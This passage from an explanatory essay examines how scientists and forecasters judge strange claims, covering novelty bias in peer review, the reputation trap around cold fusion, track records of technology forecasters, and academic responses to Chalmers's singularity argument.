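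The penalty wasn't large. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier version of the work, put it at 4.5 percentile points in the ranking for each standard deviation of extra novelty, or about seven places among 150 proposals. That would hardly matter to a proposal in the middle, but one that would have come tenth might drop to seventeenth and miss the prizes, which went to the top 12. Perceived feasibility explained less than half of the penalty. Because nobody could observe the proposals' true quality, Boudreau and colleagues admit that the most novel ones may have been worse on average.

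Scientists also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own specialities, and the difference between the nearest and farthest was about 1.1 points out of 10. This is evidence against the idea that experts mark down whatever is unfamiliar to them. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more of a proposal's problems. If so, scientists from another field may score an odd idea higher because they don't know what is wrong with it.

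Journals, by contrast, accepted novel manuscripts more often in one study. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics. They measured novelty by looking for unusual combinations of journals in each manuscript's reference list. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth.

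Manuscripts with mostly conventional references also did better, and the gap was larger, at about 16 percentage points. A paper can cite the usual literature throughout and still contain one unusual combination. Wadley, writing for the University of Michigan, reports that journals favoured novel work that was "well situated in the existing literature".

Reviewers didn't disagree with one another more about novel manuscripts than about less novel ones. In a 2021 version of the paper by Teplitskiy and colleagues, reviewers at the top journal were neutral about novelty, while its editors selected strongly for it. An editor who wants readers to notice the journal has a reason to take an interesting risk, and a reviewer doesn't have that reason.

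These findings don't necessarily conflict with the medical school's. Funding a proposal means paying for work that might fail, whereas a manuscript already has results. Scientists also choose what to submit, and some of the oddest ideas will never have become manuscripts because nobody funded them. If funders penalise novelty, the novel manuscripts that reach a journal may be unusually good. The studies also measured novelty differently, and only the medical school assigned its judges at random.

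Neither study measured whether a decision was correct. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, came closer by following manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, including those rejected there but later published elsewhere. Judging by later citations, editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited of the 808 papers eventually published, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Citations measure influence rather than truth, and an influential paper needn't have been strange. Still, this is what one would expect if editors and reviewers judge well on average but are much worse at recognising rare exceptions.

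Citations can also be slow to reveal such mistakes. NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016) describes work by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, who found that citation counts from a paper's first few years may undervalue novel research. An evaluator who checked past decisions against these early counts could conclude that it was right to reject a novel paper that other scientists were about to start using.

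However, novelty and strangeness are different. A proposal to test a common blood-pressure drug on a rare hormone disorder might be highly novel by the medical school's measure, because the two keywords had never appeared together, without seeming strange. Astrology is thousands of years old and homeopathy more than two hundred, so a paper on either could combine entirely familiar keywords and still seem ridiculous. The studies of novelty therefore can't show how journals treat claims that most scientists consider absurd. The experiments with imaginary papers are better evidence, and they suggest a real but moderate penalty.

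### The reputation trap

If the penalty is only moderate, it doesn't seem enough to explain why leading journals publish so little research on unconventional treatments. Garrow thought the reason was that people do very little of it. Strange claims may therefore be held back more by what happens before review than by reviewers.

Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, calls the problem a reputation trap. Slashdot's *Cold Fusion and the Reputation Trap* quotes his description from the magazine Aeon: "People outside the trap won't go near it, for fear of falling in." People inside can't argue their way out, because others regard them as disreputable and discount their evidence.

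A topic can get trapped in a bad reputation, perhaps after a famous claim fails. A young scientist interested in it then risks losing a job or a grant, even if she only wants to run a test, so she chooses another topic. Sandberg would call this social silliness. The few people who still work on the topic have little reputation to lose or very strong beliefs, and editors of good journals and good students avoid them. Outsiders then see no respected scientists in the field and conclude that there can't be anything in it.

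The last step is a mistake because the absence of good evidence counts against a claim only if somebody would have found the evidence had the claim been true. Suppose that competent researchers who study an effect for some years have a 90% chance of producing convincing evidence if the effect is real, and a 5% chance of seeming to do so if it isn't. If they are certain to study it, their failure to produce such evidence makes the claim's odds 9.5 times worse. But if there is only a 10% chance that any competent researchers study it, the absence of evidence makes the odds only about 1.1 times worse. An outsider who doesn't know about the trap may treat the second case like the first.

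### Cold fusion

Price's main example is cold fusion. Nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, release energy when they fuse, but they are positively charged and repel each other, so fusion normally requires enormous temperatures or high-speed collisions. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2025) recounts how the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a news conference in 1989 that they had found evidence of fusion in palladium electrodes filled with deuterium. Many groups tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. Within months most scientists regarded the claim as disreputable as well as false, and the Caltech physicist David Goodstein later called the subject a pariah field.

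The early scepticism about cold fusion had good grounds. Palladium can absorb a great deal of deuterium, but this doesn't bring the nuclei close enough together to fuse at a noticeable rate. One watt of ordinary deuterium fusion would also release nearly a trillion neutrons every second, enough to endanger anyone standing next to the apparatus. Supporters can reply that fusion inside a metal might work differently, but they then need two departures from known physics, one to explain why the nuclei fuse and another to explain why they release so few neutrons. Above all, many laboratories looked for the effect in 1989, and their failure to find it is evidence that should lower the odds that it is real.

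The decades of neglect that followed are weaker evidence. In Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a sceptical reply to Price, the blogger says he isn't qualified to judge the question and defers to the scientific consensus. This is reasonable for someone outside the field, but he can't tell from the consensus alone how much of it comes from the 1989 tests and how much from people avoiding the subject since. He also argues that nobody has detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. Ordinary deuterium fusion rarely produces gamma rays, so neutrons would have been a better choice, but this is the right kind of argument because it doesn't depend on cold fusion's reputation.

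Messinger and colleagues argue that scientists handled parts of the affair badly, even judged without hindsight. They may be right, but a field caught in a reputation trap can still be wrong. Price's essay relied heavily on the Italian inventor Andrea Rossi, who said he had built a working reactor. In 2016 Industrial Heat, which had licensed Rossi's device, announced that it had tried for more than three years to confirm his results and failed, so people who had ignored him lost nothing by doing so.

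When scientists avoid a claim to protect their reputations, the best way to find out whether they are missing something is to pay respected scientists to test it. In 2015 Google began to fund a group of about 30 researchers to re-examine cold fusion, and in 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of it. They had tried palladium loaded with hydrogen or deuterium, metal powders heated in hydrogen, and palladium in a hot, electrically charged gas. They couldn't make stable palladium samples containing as much hydrogen as some supporters say is necessary, so they didn't test every version of the claim. But they had started the project because they thought scientists might have given up too early, so their failure to find cold fusion is more persuasive than another failure by people who had never believed in it.

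In 2025, the chemist Curtis Berlinguette, who had led that group, and colleagues at the University of British Columbia reported a positive result of another kind in *Nature*. They fired deuterium ions into a piece of palladium, which physicists had long known makes a few nuclei fuse. At the same time, they used an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium into the metal from the other side. This raised the fusion rate, which they measured by counting neutrons, by about 15%.

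The collisions caused the fusion, and the electrochemistry only gave the ions more deuterium to hit. The apparatus used far more energy than the fusion released, and the experiment did not support Fleischmann and Pons's claim that an electrochemical cell alone can produce fusion heat. It did show that there was respectable physics to do close to a disreputable question. Scientists who avoided palladium and deuterium to protect their reputations could have missed it.

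### In defence of the trap

A field's bad reputation is useful because it warns scientists away before they spend time on it. No scientist has time to read the literature on perpetual motion, and a student who starts a project on it could lose several years before learning why others avoid it. A 1988 article in *Experientia* on unusual claims calls common sense "a powerful weapon" that filters out most of the nonsense on which scientists could waste time and money. A scientist who avoids a field because of its reputation is usually relying on the work of people who did check its claims.

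The same article adds that no scientist can rightly ignore an unusual claim that seems to have some merit. Better evidence can correct the wrongful rejection of a claim, but a bad reputation discourages people from collecting that evidence. The error can then last as long as the bad reputation, which persists partly because nobody has corrected the error.

Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, thinks this matters most for warnings about dangerous technologies. A new kind of catastrophe is by nature rare and hard to study, so anyone who warns of one has to speculate with little data and risks looking like a doomsayer or a crank, even if they are right. Wrongly dismissing such a warning could lead to enormous harm. A mild form of this problem may have affected the singularity, if Chalmers was right that its speculative flavour put academics off.

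Scientists could accept Price's argument without believing more strange claims. They could still think that cold fusion is almost certainly false and treat a careful test of it as normal work. The Google project took up its members' time, but they got a publication in a leading journal even though they found no evidence of cold fusion, so a young researcher could have joined without having to hope that it was real. Funders can't support tests of every discredited idea, and most of these ideas don't deserve one. For the few that do, funders can pay some good scientists to run the tests and agree in advance to publish whatever they find.

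## How well strangeness predicts what will not happen

Google could pay scientists to test cold fusion because palladium and deuterium already exist. Nobody can run an experiment today on what machines will do in 2060, so people who hear a strange forecast have less evidence to judge it by and may rely more on how strange it sounds. We can test how reliable that is by looking at old forecasts, because we now know what happened.

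### Three ways to go wrong

Yudkowsky, who named the absurdity heuristic, listed three conditions under which it fails.

The first case is when someone understands the underlying laws well enough to disregard appearances, as with the helium balloon. Yudkowsky's historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whom American prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for selling shares in the Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had told newspapers that people would be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic before many years had passed. The prosecution called such claims "absurd and deliberately misleading statements". In 1915, engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris.

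The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted some of his business partners, so the prosecutors had some reason to think that somebody was cheating the investors. A physicist in 1913 could not calculate whether transatlantic speech would work, as she could calculate the lift of a balloon, but she knew that no law of physics forbade it and that telegraph signals had already crossed the ocean by radio. She could fairly have called de Forest's claim unproven, but not absurd.

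Yudkowsky suspects that people react more strongly to an absurdity when it could ruin a plan or suggests that someone is cheating. For example, a man who says he saw a little blue man in the street seems odd, but you would object more strongly if he said the little blue man would bring you a pot of gold in exchange for your wallet. Yudkowsky had no experiment to support this, but it could explain why a forecast that comes with a share offer or a request for research money meets more hostility than the same forecast in a novel.

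The heuristic also fails when people ignore abstract evidence, such as statistics, because the conclusion breaks a familiar rule. Yudkowsky's example is the claim that extra spending on medicine, beyond what a country already spends, does nothing for health on average. People find this absurd because medicine cures diseases, but both can be true, since a country could have excellent medicine and still waste the last billion pounds it spends on it. Researchers dispute the evidence for the claim, though, so someone who rejects it isn't necessarily biased.

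The third condition is that familiar patterns may not last through the period being forecast. Yudkowsky thinks this affects most fifty-year forecasts, because the everyday rules of life change so much in that time.

Some of those rules change and others don't, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to tell them apart. Forecasters in the 1960s expected undersea colonies, as well as artificial moons that would light cities at night. Someone who assumed that people in 2000 would still live on land, sleep in the dark and wear cotton would have been more accurate.

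Deeper laws are more reliable. Yudkowsky points out that, as far as anyone knows, none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. Nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, but physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. A Victorian who used the 1850 version to reject a perpetual motion machine would still have been right, but one who assumed that uranium could release no more energy than the same weight of coal would have been wrong by a factor of more than a million.

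The third condition is the most relevant to Good's intelligence explosion. People have always been better than machines at designing machines. No known law guarantees that they always will be, although many patterns last for centuries without such a law.

### Is it better to say "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky also made the much stronger claim that the absurdity heuristic has done worse than maximum entropy over the last few centuries, and that people would have been better off saying "I don't know".

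Entropy measures how widely a person spreads their probabilities over the possible outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Someone who is certain of one outcome has an entropy of 0. With four possible outcomes, the highest entropy is 2, when a person gives each outcome 25%. A maximum-entropy forecaster assumes nothing except the list of outcomes, so they treat them all as equally likely. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving each answer 50%.

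One way to compare forecasters is to multiply together the probabilities they gave to whatever actually happened. Suppose ten forecasts sound absurd, and one of them comes true. The maximum-entropy forecaster, who says "I don't know" and gives each a 50% chance, scores 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. A scoffer who gives each a 1% chance scores 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.009. Someone who gives each a 10% chance scores about 0.039. The scoffer is overconfident and does about four times worse than the person who says 10%, but still about nine times better than the maximum-entropy forecaster.

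The scoffer would do worse than maximum entropy only if more than about 15% of the absurd forecasts came true. If the scoffer gave each forecast one chance in a million, that threshold would fall to 5%. If the scoffer gave them no chance, a single success would reduce the score to zero.

Yudkowsky seems to have had this last case in mind, because he wrote that the heuristic "ruled out" what happened as too absurd to consider. If so, he was right that this is worse than admitting ignorance. But his argument is against giving strange claims a probability of zero, and someone who gives them 1% can still treat strangeness as evidence.

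The probability people give a forecast also depends on how they list the outcomes. Suppose ten experts make ten incompatible forecasts about how most homes will get their power in 2100. Someone who treats each as a separate yes-or-no question and gives it 50% has assigned 500% in total. If the ten forecasts are the only options and are equally likely, each should get 10%. A detailed forecast with a million equally likely rivals should get about one in a million. In that case, someone who says "I don't know" and someone who scoffs at the forecast would give it much the same probability.

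### The forecasts that nobody remembers

In Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, someone describes the internet to a listener in 1901. The listener hears that a worldwide network of adding machines will carry moving pictures by pretending that they are numbers, and naturally concludes that the speaker is mad.

Critics reply that people in 1901 could have heard many equally absurd stories, and that hardly any of them came true. We remember the internet because it is one of the few that did. To judge how reliable the listener's reaction was, we need to count all the absurd forecasts, including the ones that failed.

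Suppose that people in 1901 heard 100,000 forecasts as strange as the internet, that 50 of them came true, and that the following century brought 100 great changes, including those 50. Half of the great changes would have sounded absurd in advance, yet each absurd forecast would have had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of coming true. Yudkowsky and his critics can therefore both be right. Someone who leaves everything absurd out of their picture of the future will miss half of the great changes, even though they would almost always be right to dismiss any one absurd forecast, for the same reason as the filter in the earlier example.

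The wording of the 1901 story also makes it sound stranger than necessary. Almost anything sounds absurd in odd enough words. An engineer might have been less shocked to hear that people would build very fast electrical calculators and connect them by telegraph. She could also have asked how a picture turns into numbers, and learned that a machine divides it into dots and records the brightness of each one. People making true claims can usually answer such questions. Someone who says that a particular shade of blue cancels gravity will struggle to explain what happens if the paint is slightly greener.

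But the weirdness heuristic is a way to avoid asking those questions, so the engineer would have to stop using it to find out that the story made sense.

### Scoring old forecasts

Nobody has a list of everything that sounded absurd in 1901. The nearest substitutes are collections of old technology forecasts in which researchers have counted both failures and successes.

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated these forecasts on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best rating. About 45% were accurate, according to a summary in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser,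 2016).

The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, and many uses for lasers. The worst included human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

The failures sound stranger than the successes to people who grew up with satellite television, as we would expect if the weirdness heuristic worked. But nobody asked the public in 1967 how absurd or how likely each item seemed, so we can't tell whether people's sense of strangeness would have picked out the failures then.

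Albright's study gives some evidence of overconfidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. That statement is ambiguous, but they also printed a second list of 25 less likely innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser calculates that 5 to 1 odds imply a probability of about 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were more likely than that. If so, they were right about half as often as they expected. Even untrained people do better on difficult general knowledge questions, getting 70 to 80% right when they say they are 90% sure.

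Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains why so few collections are any better. Old forecasters were usually vague, rarely said how confident they were, and left nothing to compare their results with. A comparison is needed because a person can get nearly everything right by making easy predictions, such as that the world will still contain vacuum cleaners.

His employer at the time, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, paid for a new study with a target of at least 400 long-range forecasts (Mullins, 2018). The study scored every forecast as a guess about when something would first happen, which produced some odd results. For example, in 1975 somebody correctly forecast which large antennas would make up a network of space communication stations in 1985, but the study marked this as wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already there in 1972. Muehlhauser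 warns against drawing major conclusions from the study, although other researchers could rescore its forecasts with a better method.

The most useful collection of predictions for testing the weirdness heuristic comes from three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) asked the research group Arb to score the predictions in their essays, books and interviews. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored their stories. Choosing these writers avoids one kind of bias, because people remember them for their fiction and not for having been right.

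Karnofsky counted only predictions made at least 30 years ahead. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that people in 2014 would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by 1983. Heinlein predicted that medicine would conquer cancer, the common cold and tooth decay.

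Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 4 meant the prediction went beyond existing trends or was oddly detailed, and a 5 meant there had been no trend to base it on. Predictions rated 4 or 5 are the most likely to have sounded strange. The table compares them with the easier ones, leaving out any that Arb considered ambiguous or a near miss.

| Writer | Difficult predictions that came true | Easier predictions that came true |
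|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 10 of 21 (48%) | 13 of 31 (42%) |
| Clarke | 14 of 24 (58%) | 115 of 253 (45%) |
| Heinlein | 1 of 17 (6%) | 18 of 43 (42%) |
| Total | 25 of 62 (40%) | 146 of 327 (45%) |

Heinlein's difficult predictions did much worse than his easier ones, but Asimov's and Clarke's did slightly better, which we would not expect if strangeness were a strong sign that a prediction is false. Accuracy seems to have depended more on who made the prediction than on how far it departed from the trend.

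The numbers are small, and difficulty isn't quite the same as strangeness. Arb's raters also knew how the predictions had turned out. Their label for a 5 included the word "prescient", which may have tempted them to give high ratings to predictions that came true.

The 40% also doesn't apply to every strange claim. Asimov had already rejected most of the absurd things a person could say about 2014, so the table shows how often strange forecasts come true when a well-informed person has judged them likely. Someone who hears a strange forecast from a random person should expect a much lower rate.

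Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history, and he concluded that people shouldn't ignore such forecasts on the grounds that futurists are always wrong. Forecasts about AI might turn out to be like Asimov's or like Heinlein's, and he thinks that uncertainty is reason enough to take them seriously. If the two possibilities were equally likely, a difficult forecast would have a 27% chance of being right, based on the figures in the table. That is far from negligible, although an intelligence explosion is a bigger departure from experience than reading on a telephone.

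### A harsher examiner

The programmer Dan Luu thinks Karnofsky was too generous. Arb counted as right some predictions that something "may well" happen, which can hardly be wrong. Karnofsky's percentages also leave out near misses, which Luu would count as misses. Counting every ambiguous prediction and near miss as wrong lowers the three writers' overall success rate from 44% to 37%.

Luu did his own scoring of predictions by well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list, judging each one exactly as written. Many were too vague to score. Of those he could score, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%.

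Kurzweil did more than anyone else to make the singularity famous, and his measured accuracy depends heavily on the scoring. His admirers repeat his claim to have been right 86% of the time. Volunteers who judged his 1999 predictions for 2009 rated about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil*, called him an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". His predictions for 2019 did much worse, and 52% of the volunteers' verdicts on them were a flat "false".

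According to Luu, the predictions that Kurzweil got right tended to be dull. For example, Kurzweil predicted that the economy wouldn't collapse and that many deaf people would have cochlear implants. His more exciting predictions failed, such as his 2001 forecast that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. A reader who rejected whatever sounded strange would have done well on these predictions.

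But data available in 2001 would also have given the reader a better reason to reject the life expectancy forecast. Kurzweil based it on the claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year. Luu puts the true figure at about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, much of it from preventing early deaths, which doesn't make old people live longer.

Luu found that most of the futurists knew a little about many subjects, applied one or two big ideas to all of them, and didn't learn from their mistakes. He contrasted them with people who understood a subject in detail, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right, and the Microsoft executives who foresaw in the 1990s how important the web browser would become. Luu chose these people from memory because they had done well, so their success can't prove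 that experts predict better. Steve Ballmer, a later head of Microsoft, was also an expert, but he wrongly said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

Albright similarly recommends looking for long-lasting trends in the underlying technology, where falling costs let more people experiment and so keep the trend going. This seems to work best with computers. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, although they couldn't explain why. They also found that forecasters expected events too late as often as too early, even though people usually accuse technology forecasters of being too optimistic. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that forecasters are generally too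 optimistic, but gives computers and wireless telephones as technologies that surprised even some of their makers.

### Too much and too little about AI

Forecasters have long expected thinking machines too soon. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams started from how quickly coal production was doubling and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

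Some of these forecasts are hard to judge as right or wrong. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that beat people at chess would count. If so, the forecast came true when a computer defeated the world champion in 1997, but the forecaster probably didn't mean a machine that could only play chess.

Past predictions that the singularity would come by dates that have now passed are a good reason to distrust the next early date. They are a much weaker reason to think that the singularity will never happen, because they would also have failed if it were going to happen in 2070.

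More recently, careful forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament about threats to humanity. The participants included experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers encouraged the two groups to debate and try to persuade each other. Because many of the questions would not be settled for decades, they also experimented with rewarding people for predicting what the other participants would say.

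The institute later checked the forecasts for AI questions with nearer deadlines and found that both experts and superforecasters had expected too little progress. Its 2026 expert panel seems to have made the same mistake, since AI systems were already doing better on standard tests than the typical panellist's forecasts implied.

Superforecasters may have been poorly prepared to forecast AI progress three years ahead. They earned the name in a project run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, where most questions were about events one to six months away. Tetlock has also written that in an earlier study of political experts, accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the results and found a smaller decline than he had expected. The experts' probabilities were off by an average of about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and about 16 for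 longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. They also became somewhat worse at telling which events would happen. But forecasters can learn from past elections when predicting a country's next two, and nobody in 2022 had a comparable history for predicting the abilities of AI systems in 2025.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have a modest record on AI. The site discusses a Brier score of 0.207. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Giving about 55% to the correct answer on every question would score 0.207. Metaculus warns that a good record on many AI questions wouldn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one, such as when machines will match human abilities.

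Some recent predictions have also been too ambitious. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described in detail how AI systems could take over AI research and far surpass people within about three years. AI Futures, the organisation behind it, later compared the scenario with events and found that progress had been slower than described. If progress ran at two-thirds of the expected speed, a change forecast for three years away would take four and a half. That delay would matter to a company planning its budget, but it would hardly justify dismissing the scenario as absurd.

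Most of these errors are about different things. The experts and superforecasters underestimated how well AI systems would do on particular tests by a particular date, while Simon, Good and Adams overestimated how soon machines would transform the world. Both errors can occur together if machines pass tests sooner than people expect but take longer to change how everybody lives. Someone who was right about the tests therefore still has to show why the larger change should follow.

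### Every long-run future is strange

Karnofsky has also argued that it is pointless to reject a strange view of humanity's future for being strange, because there is no other kind. The view that sounds most normal is that the world economy will continue to grow by about 2% a year, as people alive today are used to. Karnofsky asks what would happen if it did so for another 8,200 years:

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

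The economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support at least three economies as large as the world's today. Economic value can grow without using more material, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Even so, it is hard to imagine what could make one atom worth that much.

So growth at this rate almost certainly has to end. It could speed up until it reaches some physical limit, slow down until the economy stagnates, or stop because civilisation collapses. Karnofsky thinks each would be a dramatic break with what we consider normal. And 8,200 years is short compared with the age of our species, so we would be living in a very unusual period whichever happened.

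This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the prediction that AI will transform the future because they expect the future to be normal. If every possible long-run future is equally strange, strangeness can't help us choose between them. Its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so we have to use other evidence.

The argument is much weaker for predicting dates. At 2% a year, the economy grows about sevenfold in a century and about fiftyfold in two. Those are large changes, but the number of atoms doesn't rule them out. The projected growth becomes absurd only over thousands of years, while most people who reject an intelligence explosion are thinking about their own lifetimes or their children's.

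Stagnation also needn't seem strange to the people who live through it. If growth fell from 2% to zero over 600 years, by a tenth of a percentage point every 30 years, the economy would end up several hundred times as large as it is now, and no generation would notice a sudden break. A historian looking back over 10,000 years might call the period of growth extraordinary, but a person who expected the next few decades to resemble the last few would have been right nearly every time.

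Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about the future of AI often result from different choices about history, such as how long a period to consider and what shape progress usually takes. Karnofsky considers thousands of years, over which the present looks like a brief spike. A sceptic who considers only the last fifty years sees steady growth and many failed predictions of upheaval, so the two can agree on the facts and still disagree about which future would be strange.

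If growth must end within the next 8,200 years and is equally likely to end in any century, the chance that it ends in this one is 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. If it must end within 1,000 years, the chance is 10%. Both figures include the chances of a slowdown and a collapse as well as an explosion. Karnofsky needs evidence about AI itself to justify a higher probability for an intelligence explosion this century, and a sceptic who wants a lower probability needs a reason to think one is less likely this century than in others.

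## How academics answered Chalmers's argument for a singularity

David Chalmers used an argument about AI itself to try to answer whether machines will set off an intelligence explosion, a question that growth rates and old forecasts can't settle. By 2012, more than two dozen people, most of them academics, had replied in print. Their replies are useful because Chalmers had broken a strange idea into steps, so critics could say which step was wrong.

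### The argument

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers defines human-level AI as AI at least as intelligent as an average person. He calls a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. He calls it AI++, or superintelligence, if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises, and Chalmers adds the words "absent defeaters" to each:

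1. People will build human-level AI before long.
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

He concludes that AI++ will arrive before too long, again absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Other supporters gave much earlier dates. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity", predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

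A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban on research or a loss of interest could be one. Chalmers didn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion almost empty. If machines weren't able to design better machines, for example, one of his premises would be false, but their inability wouldn't be a defeater.

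Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The first, the emulation argument, is that the brain is a machine whose parts interact according to natural laws. If people can eventually simulate any such machine closely, they can simulate a brain, and the simulation will behave roughly as a person does. The second, the evolutionary argument, is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone to avoid a dispute about whether machines really think, since a machine that only seemed superintelligent would still transform the world.

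The step to AI+ depends on people finding an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning are extendible, because programmers can improve nearly any program and researchers can improve a learning algorithm. Chalmers says having children isn't, because getting better at conceiving them wouldn't make them more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't extendible on its own either, because making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. He thinks emulation would still help, since researchers could run the copies faster, modify them and study how they think.

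For the last step, Chalmers relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best machine that people can design is 10% more intelligent than they are. According to the thesis, that machine can design one that is at least 10% more intelligent again, and so on. After n generations, the intelligence of the latest machine, as a multiple of ours, is at least:

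1.1ⁿ

This passes 100, which Chalmers suggests as a possible threshold for superintelligence, in the 49th generation. He expects the generations to follow quickly because the machines' hardware would be much faster than brains.

### A panel of AI researchers

Chalmers thought it was a shame that academics had resisted the idea of a singularity, perhaps because it sounded speculative. But some leading AI researchers had just discussed the idea and were not convinced.

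Eric Horvitz set up a panel on the long-term future of AI while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Horvitz (2014) writes in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that one group studied near-term concerns, another more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third legal and ethical questions. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Margaret Boden.

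Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a coming singularity. The panel suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

The opinion of 25 experts is evidence, but outsiders had little chance to check the reasoning behind it. The panel still hadn't issued a final report when Horvitz and Selman republished their summary three years later in *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012).

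Bart Selman, the other chair, later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. That is a sensible reason to change one's mind. It also suggests that these researchers had been calm earlier because the machines of the time performed poorly. Someone who believed that diminishing returns rule out an intelligence explosion would have no reason to drop that belief because computers had learned to recognise pictures.

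### Twenty-six commentaries

The largest response to Chalmers appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In *Introduction*, the guest editor, Awret (2012), writes that he and Chalmers discussed the project after a conference on consciousness in Tucson. The journal received enough invited and submitted commentaries to fill two issues. It published 26, written by 28 people, including nine philosophers and eight AI researchers.

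In his reply to the commentaries, Chalmers counted about four that firmly expected a singularity. Another eleven or so leaned that way or discussed the possibility sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were firmly sceptical. He didn't place the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness, in any group.

Chalmers said that three of the seven firm sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail: Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky. He said the other four, Igor Aleksander, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, expressed their doubts "without really engaging these arguments".

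The count can't show that most academics were sympathetic or that most firm sceptics hadn't engaged with the argument. People who agree to write about the singularity are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are, and one contributor worked for the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to the subject. Chalmers was also judging replies to his own paper.

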